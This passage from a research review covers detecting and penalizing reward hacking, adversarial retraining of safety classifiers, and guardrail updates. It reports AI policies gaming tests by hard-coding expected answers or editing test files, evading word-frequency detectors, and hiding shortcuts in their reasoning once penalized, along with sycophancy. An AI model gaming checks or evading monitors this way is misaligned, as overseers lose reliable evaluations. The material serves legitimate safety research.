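| Classifier using word frequencies | 83% | 0.8 ms |
| Classifier using 22 features of the code | 75% | 1.2 ms |
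| Probe reading the states after a question about honesty | 91% | 31 ms |
| Probe reading the states as the model writes | 92% | 3.2 ms |
| Probes and code features combined | 99% | 8.4 ms |

The judge was nearly perfect at ranking cheats in the read-only tasks, where programs stored the expected answers. It did poorly on edited tests, although its question mentioned them and it had both versions of the test file. Describing a kind of cheating to a judge does not ensure that the judge will recognize it. The comparison favors the trained classifiers, since they had learned from thousands of cheats by the same model and the judge had seen none.

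### Penalties from text and from internal states

Jiang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B with several of these classifiers as penalties, on tasks with read-only tests. A program earned 1 point for passing the visible tests and lost λ times its cheating score, which ranged from 0 to 1. The next table gives results for λ = 10 on problems left out of this training. It shows cheats as a share of programs that passed the visible tests, and honest passes as a share of all attempts.

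| Source of the penalty | Cheats, steps 20–120 | Cheats, steps 140–240 | Honest passes, steps 20–120 | Honest passes, steps 140–240 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe reading the states as the model writes | 1.5% | 0.5% | 30.8% | 24.5% |
| Probe reading the states after a question about honesty | 3.9% | 1.1% | 32.8% | 29.3% |
| 22 features of the code | 2.5% | 1.2% | 34.8% | 33.3% |
| Word frequencies | 4.7% | 19.8% | 29.0% | 14.6% |

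Without a penalty, about 85% of passing programs in the first period were cheats, and 8.3% of attempts passed honestly. All four penalties brought a large improvement at first, but the word-frequency classifier later failed. On the policy's own training programs, its correct rankings fell from 96% to 14%, and cheats rose to 46% of passing programs. A few runs accounted for much of this change, so the average is uncertain. The probe that reads the model's states as it writes was not used in those runs, but it recognized 96% of the cheats that the word-frequency classifier missed.

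The failure was an artifact exploit, because the classifier relied on wording that a cheating program does not need. The classifier with 22 code features also works only from the text, but its features are closer to the cheat, such as whether the expected answers appear in the program. The policy did not learn to evade it within 240 steps. The important difference therefore seems to be whether the features are necessary to the cheat, not whether they come from text or internal states.

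False alarms did damage even though few honest programs were flagged. An earlier version of the honesty-question probe was trained on labels that omitted many failed attempts. Late in the first 120 steps, it scored only 2.9% of honest passing programs at 0.5 or higher. But honest passing programs averaged about 0.2, so with λ = 10 they lost about 2 points on average, twice what they earned for passing. By step 360, 90% of attempts contained no program. After the researchers retrained the probe on fuller labels, 26.2% of attempts still passed honestly between steps 260 and 360.

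A small penalty failed for a different reason. Cheating remained worthwhile even when the probe detected it. With λ = 0.5, a cheat that the probe scored at 0.88 still earned 0.56 points, while a failed honest attempt earned about −0.08. In these runs, 81% of passing programs cheated under the probe that reads the states as the model writes and 53% under the other, a difference the researchers could not explain. Some of the training problems had deliberately wrong tests, which no honest program could pass.

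### Why this probe lasted longer

Jiang and colleagues' probe kept working, while Wong and colleagues' ordinary probe failed. The two studies differed in several ways, and no experiment has varied them one at a time.

The training data probably mattered most at the start. The successful probe was trained on about 133,000 records of the same model doing the same kind of task, including failed attempts to cheat. The unsuccessful one was trained on deception in other tasks and missed half of the cheats before the policy's training began. The more specific probe that Wong and colleagues trained on their own policy's cheats also suppressed cheating. The range of tasks in the data matters too. When Jiang and colleagues trained one type of probe only on tasks with editable tests, its ranking accuracy on read-only tasks fell from 99.7% to 67.1%, although another type's accuracy fell only to 95.9%.

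The successful probe's penalty could also reach ten times the reward for passing, while the ordinary probe's penalty equalled the reward for a correct program. But a large penalty works only if the probe gives honest programs scores close to zero. Under the successful probe, honest programs lost about 0.05 points on average. Wong and colleagues saw runs collapse at a much smaller maximum penalty because their probe also gave honest work nonzero scores.

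The policy also had far fewer chances to find a weakness in the probe. Jiang and colleagues generated eight attempts per step, or 2,880 over 360 steps. Wong and colleagues generated 102,400 programs in each run, about 36 times as many. The probe might therefore have failed if the policy had made more attempts.

The models had 8 billion and 4 billion parameters, and neither study tested whether size mattered. The constraint on how far the policy could drift from its original behavior does not seem to explain the result. Jiang and colleagues made it 1,000 times weaker in some runs, and only 2.8% of passing programs cheated.

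Earlier work on lie detectors supports several of these explanations. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) used a lie detector when labelling answers for training. Some policies trained with GRPO learned to evade the detector and deceived in more than 85% of cases. Others became honest when the detector caught enough lies or the restraint on drift from the starting model was strong enough. Policies that learned from a fixed set of answers, without exploring new ones, deceived in fewer than 25% of cases at realistic detection rates.

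A penalty can also make cheating harder to see without making it rarer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally penalized the model's written reasoning for shortcuts. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts taken without mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

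### Choosing between the two kinds of check

A judge that is told the purpose is a better defence than a trained classifier against semantic exploits that nobody has labelled, because the classifier can miss kinds of cheating that its examples leave out. The judge in Wong and colleagues' programming task initially caught two-thirds of the cheats without being told about the flaw. But the small judge's trouble with edited tests shows that a judge must be capable enough to apply the concept.

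Artifact exploits defeated both the large Qwen judge and the word-frequency classifier. They worked less well against stronger judges and against classifiers whose features were close to the cheat itself. Probes trained on the policy's own attempts gave the best results, though only over short training runs. Retraining a classifier on the cheats it misses might also help.

Neither a judge told the rule's purpose nor a classifier trained on labels can make up for missing evidence. A judge that reads only the final program cannot detect an edited test file, and a judge without a reference may not recognize an invented date. In these cases, a record of file changes, a hidden test or a source to compare with would help more than a better concept of cheating.

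Judges and classifiers also differ in when they need the most computation. A judge needs only a few labelled examples, to set its threshold, but a large model has to read every answer. In the programming task, a model with 235 billion parameters supervised one with 4 billion. Jiang and colleagues' probe took about 0.1 seconds of a 107-second training step, but GPT-5.4 had first judged 136,900 records to provide labels.

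The false alarm rate depended more on how well the check fitted the task than on the kind of check. The combined classifier caught 99% of cheats while flagging 1% of honest records, whereas the medical probe, trained on other data, flagged almost half of the acceptable answers. Wong and colleagues found no method that removed cheating completely without making the policy worse at its task. Neither study trained a policy under a judge and a probe together, so it is unknown whether evading both would be much harder.

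## Retraining a classifier on its own failures: injury in stories

When a classifier misses a cheat, its developer can label the case, add it to the training data and retrain it. The park authority did this with covered vans, and each repair left the delivery firm with a less valuable plan. The firm had only seven plans, but a real agent may have thousands. Retraining can therefore work only if the failures run out or become too hard to find.

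Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tested this at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They used a deliberately simple rule. A language model reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth, in which no one may be injured. A classifier scores each proposed sentence for injury and rejects those that score too high. Some of the classifier's mistakes are due to its small size, 304 million parameters.

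### How people defined injury and searched for failures

Labellers judged whether the new sentence contained an injury, answering "Yes", "No" or "Unsure". The researchers told them to follow the most natural interpretation of the text. A sentence counted if it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an injury already mentioned was worse than it had seemed. The injury had to begin by the end of the sentence and be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death counted too. In training, the researchers treated "Unsure" as injurious because they wanted a cautious classifier.

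The first classifier learned from 166,210 story excerpts, about a tenth of them injurious. Three rounds of searching followed:

- **Writing by hand.** Contractors wrote excerpts that they believed contained an injury but that scored below 5%. This gave 1,492 training examples.
- **Paraphrasing.** The language model GPT-3 reworded the handwritten failures, and people labelled the versions that the classifier passed. This gave 12,514 examples.
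- **Rewriting with a tool.** An interface highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. This gave 4,904 examples.

The researchers trained a new classifier after each round. They removed an ordinary example for every new one, so all four classifiers learned from the same number of excerpts.

### What retraining changed

| Measure | First classifier | Final classifier |
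| --- | --- | --- |
| Injuries missed in ordinary text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| False alarms on harmless sentences | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Average time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

After retraining, ordinary error had hardly changed, but the time needed to find a new failure had roughly doubled. As in the park gate example, ordinary error was a poor guide to how well the classifier would withstand a deliberate search for failures. Ziegler and colleagues estimated that about 2.2 in 100,000 sentences accepted by the final classifier would contain an injury. Someone reading accepted sentences at random would have to read about 45,000 to find one, but a contractor using the tool found one in 26 minutes. The contractors had an advantage because they could write sentences that the story model was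 unlikely to produce.

The final classifier caught most of the failures that contractors had found in earlier versions. The failures they found in the final classifier also got past the earlier versions nearly as often, so most of these weaknesses had been there from the start, and retraining had not simply moved the failures elsewhere.

Still, a doubling is modest. If a classifier has many flaws that are all equally easy to find, halving their number doubles the average time needed to find one. Under that assumption, nearly 19,000 new examples removed about half of the flaws. If people find the easiest flaws first, more than half may remain.

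### Disputes and misreadings

In some of the remaining failures, the classifier mislabeled a clear injury. In others, people could disagree about whether the sentence described an injury. More training can correct the first kind of failure, but someone has to decide what the rule covers before a disputed case can have a correct label.

The four classifiers together missed only four different injuries in the ordinary test set:

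| What the new sentence conveys | Classifiers that missed it | Researchers' judgment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A character named Alex has died | First three | Clearly an injury |
| A man looked unwell at an earlier meeting | Final | Probably an injury, but he may have been drunk |
| Someone must stay for a few nights after a fight | Second | Arguably reveals a worse injury |
| A character had a past life, and so once died | All four | Technically an injury |

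Only the first is a clear misreading, and the final classifier caught it. Both of its misses were disputable. Like Waismann's cat that came back from the dead, the past life is a case that the people who wrote the definition probably did not have in mind.

Two labellers disagreed on 10.2% of the excerpts written to defeat a classifier, compared with 0.39% of ordinary excerpts. In the training data, labellers judged only 46% of the handwritten examples and 62% of the tool-assisted ones injurious. The contractors had to lower the classifier's score while keeping what they considered an injury, which was easiest if the injury was faint or indirect. In one excerpt, a text message in an agreed code reveals that a man has been wounded. An attentive reader can work that out, so the classifier's low score was an error, but other excerpts only hint at harm.

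The "Unsure" option was mistakenly removed for the final tests, so labellers marked many borderline excerpts "Yes". This made misreadings harder to separate from disputable cases, and the 26 minutes is therefore the time taken to find either one.

Plain misreadings remained. After about an hour with the tool, one of the researchers found a sentence that a classifier passed even though a character explicitly dies in it. This looks like an artifact exploit, because the rest of the sentence is about ships and pilots and has no bearing on the death. The contractors had mostly found indirect injuries, so how long a search takes depends on who is searching and what they look for.

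### Adversarial Reward Auditing

Ziegler and colleagues also tried to train a language model to write stories the classifier would misjudge, but it often produced false alarms instead of missed injuries, and its examples were too alike. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, automated the search for flaws in a reward model.

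Two models train against each other while the reward model stays fixed. The Hacker learns to write answers that get a high reward without being detected. The Auditor, a small classifier, learns to tell those answers from good ones using the reward model's internal state. It keeps training on earlier answers it missed so that it can still detect old exploits.

The researchers then freeze the Auditor and train a new policy, which receives

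reward = reward model's score × A^γ

Here A is the Auditor's estimated probability that the answer is genuine, and γ controls how severely doubt reduces the reward. With γ = 2, an answer with A = 0.9 keeps 81% of its reward, and one with A = 0.2 keeps 4%.

Beigi and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the Hacker's answers and used it without the Auditor, which is close to what Ziegler and colleagues did with their classifier. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model:

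| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Original reward model | Retrained reward model | With the Auditor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Average answer length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Programs that game the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Programs that pass hidden tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

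Retraining the reward model removed about three-quarters of the rise in sycophancy and nearly half of the rise in test gaming. The Auditor removed 93% of the rise in sycophancy and 73% of the rise in gaming, and the policy lost almost none of its helpfulness. The gaming figures depend on GPT-4's labels of which programs gamed the tests.

Beigi and colleagues explain the difference by saying that a retrained reward model is a one-time fix that a policy can learn to get around, while the Auditor checks every answer during training. But the Auditor is also frozen while the new policy trains. The Auditor may have done better because it had already faced a Hacker that adapted to it, or because the reward model's internal state contains information that its score leaves out. The comparison doesn't separate these explanations.

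The Auditor's error rates, counting both false alarms and false passes, were between 4.4% and 8.6%. Genuine answers kept about 79% to 82% of their reward, and exploits kept 5% to 7%. Raising γ past its best value reduced exploits further but made the policy worse at its tasks.

The Auditor learns what a genuine answer is from answers that people preferred and that the researchers then checked against a measure of the task. Beigi and colleagues accept that it may miss failures caused by faulty preference data. Without a measure to check the answers against, people who prefer flattery would teach the Auditor that flattery is genuine.

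### A guardrail in production

Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, sells a guardrail classifier with 1.7 billion parameters that screens conversations with its customers' language models. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that has updated this classifier since April 2026.

An update starts when the company's staff confirm that a new kind of harmful request has been getting through. They describe it, define its boundary and supply at least 30 examples. For gambling, a request counts as harmful if it advances gambling, for instance by coaching someone to bet. A request that discourages gambling or studies it as a social problem does not count, even if it uses much the same words.

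Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. The system also turns the staff's boundary into judging instructions for that scenario, and a language-model judge uses them to check the labels. After retraining on the new examples and those kept from earlier updates, the classifier screens live conversations without these instructions.

Ming and colleagues followed six updates, each for a different threat. The scores are F1 out of 100, so both missed threats and false alarms lower them. AdaptiveGuard is an earlier system that retrains when an input looks unusual.

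| Threat | Before the updates | After all six | Best fixed guardrail | AdaptiveGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.2 | 93.4 | 93.6 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 99.1 | 27.1 | 18.8 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 99.2 | 88.8 | 70.1 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.2 | 84.2 | 86.4 |
| Requests framed as role-play | 84.1 | 97.9 | 86.6 | 94.5 |
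| Requests in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 97.0 | 78.4 | 92.5 |

An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours when people did the work. Over two months the system closed 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a language that had little training data and that the models writing the examples handled poorly.

The comparison favors the updated guardrail because the fixed ones were not trained on Sangfor's boundaries. A high score shows only that the classifier's decisions match those boundaries. The company's categories of harm follow the content rules of the country where it operates. An update can make the classifier apply a rule about territorial claims more consistently without improving the rule.

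Repairs lasted, but they gave little protection against the next threat. Before each of the five later threats got its own update, earlier updates had raised the score on it by only 3 to 11 points. Ming and colleagues do not measure how long an attacker needs to find a new failure after each update, so we can't tell from their results whether failures become harder to find.

### When repeated repair should converge

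Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, prove that repair can converge. In their game, a generator rewrites labelled examples to mislead a safety classifier, and the classifier retrains on the results. The generator tries to maximize

classifier's average loss − β × distance from a reference model

The loss is high when the classifier gives the true label a low probability, and β limits how far the generator can depart from what the reference model would write. With a suitable β, the two models approach an equilibrium where neither can do better by changing alone. The proof assumes that every rewritten example keeps its true label and that each model finds its best response in every round.

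The classifier can still fail at equilibrium. The generator's best response multiplies the reference model's probability of producing each text by exp(loss/β), then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the reference model produces one kind of text once in a million attempts, and the classifier's loss on it is 5 higher than on other text. The generator then produces it about once in 6,700 attempts with β = 1, and about once in 46 with β = 0.5. A generator that must stay close to ordinary text may rarely produce text that exposes a flaw in the classifier that a less restricted agent would find.

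Other guarantees have similar limits. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) proves that a language model at equilibrium responds safely to every prompt, but "safely" means that a reward model gives the response a score of at least zero. The paper acknowledges that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reports convergence in theory but leaves stability at large scale for further study.

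Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated retraining with consistent labels. They trained a small policy against a reward model, collected new answers and retrained the reward model, repeating this for four rounds. A much larger model supplied all the labels and stood in for people's true preferences. The reward model's scores moved closer to the larger model's, but most methods gained little after the third round. With every method, the policy still exploited the reward model to some extent after the fourth. Keeping the data from every round worked best.

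These results suggest that repair should converge when three conditions hold:

- **The flaws are of few kinds.** Closing one example should also close others like it. An Auditor trained on either sycophancy or excessive length could detect the other fairly well, ranking an exploit below a genuine answer 75% to 77% of the time. Between either of these and gaming in code, the figure was only 55% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Many patches to the simulated regulations blocked only the wording of an exploit, whereas the coding probe trained on cheats from earlier runs suppressed cheating in new runs of the same task.
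- **Discovery is fast compared with exploitation.** In the mathematics experiments, blocking one exploit could soon lead the policy to another. A developer can pause training to make a repair, and Wolf and colleagues found it safest to restart the policy from its original state each time. When they kept training an exploitative policy instead, its average true reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. A guardrail in use can't pause its attackers, so each threat stays open until someone notices it and an update is ready.
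- **The labels are correct.** The story labellers could read everything the classifier read, and a story has no hidden facts, unlike the case of the van on the blind side of the park gate.

Retraining a classifier on its failures is unlikely to converge when its flaws are numerous and unrelated, when each round creates as many flaws as it fixes, or when the people who label the cases disagree about the rule.

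### The cost of a widening boundary

A repair can also close a gap by making the classifier reject everything that resembles the failure. Suppose each repair wrongly blocks another 1% of the acceptable cases that still get through. After 15 repairs, the classifier would block about 14% of acceptable cases. At a rate of 15 threats every two months, with one repair for each, it would block about 60% after a year.

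Sangfor's updates avoided this by including harmless examples that closely resemble the harmful ones, such as warnings against gambling. Deng and colleagues note that classifiers learn shortcuts and raise false alarms when such examples are scarce. The mix of hard and easy examples also mattered. When Ming and colleagues retrained only on gambling examples that the old classifier had found hard, the new one wrongly flagged 8.77% of harmless cases. Adding back some easy examples, mostly from the side the old classifier already handled well, reduced this to 1.50%. For role-play, the false alarm rate fell from 66.87% before the updates to 1.71%. The guardrail's F1 score on XSTest, a public test for excessive caution, rose from 79.7 to 82.7 over the six updates, so its boundary does not seem to have widened generally.

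The injury classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences from the start. This did little harm to the stories, because the model could write another sentence, and raters judged the filtered stories almost as good as the unfiltered ones. But a person whose medical question is blocked may have no substitute. The false alarm rate stayed steady partly because the researchers chose a new threshold for each classifier to protect story quality. Comparisons at other thresholds also showed no clear harm from retraining.

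Disputed cases can also widen the boundary, because a search produces so many of them and counting every "Unsure" as an injury teaches the classifier a broader rule than many readers would accept. A developer could leave these cases out of the training data, but the classifier would still have to accept or reject similar sentences, and nobody would have decided which it should do.
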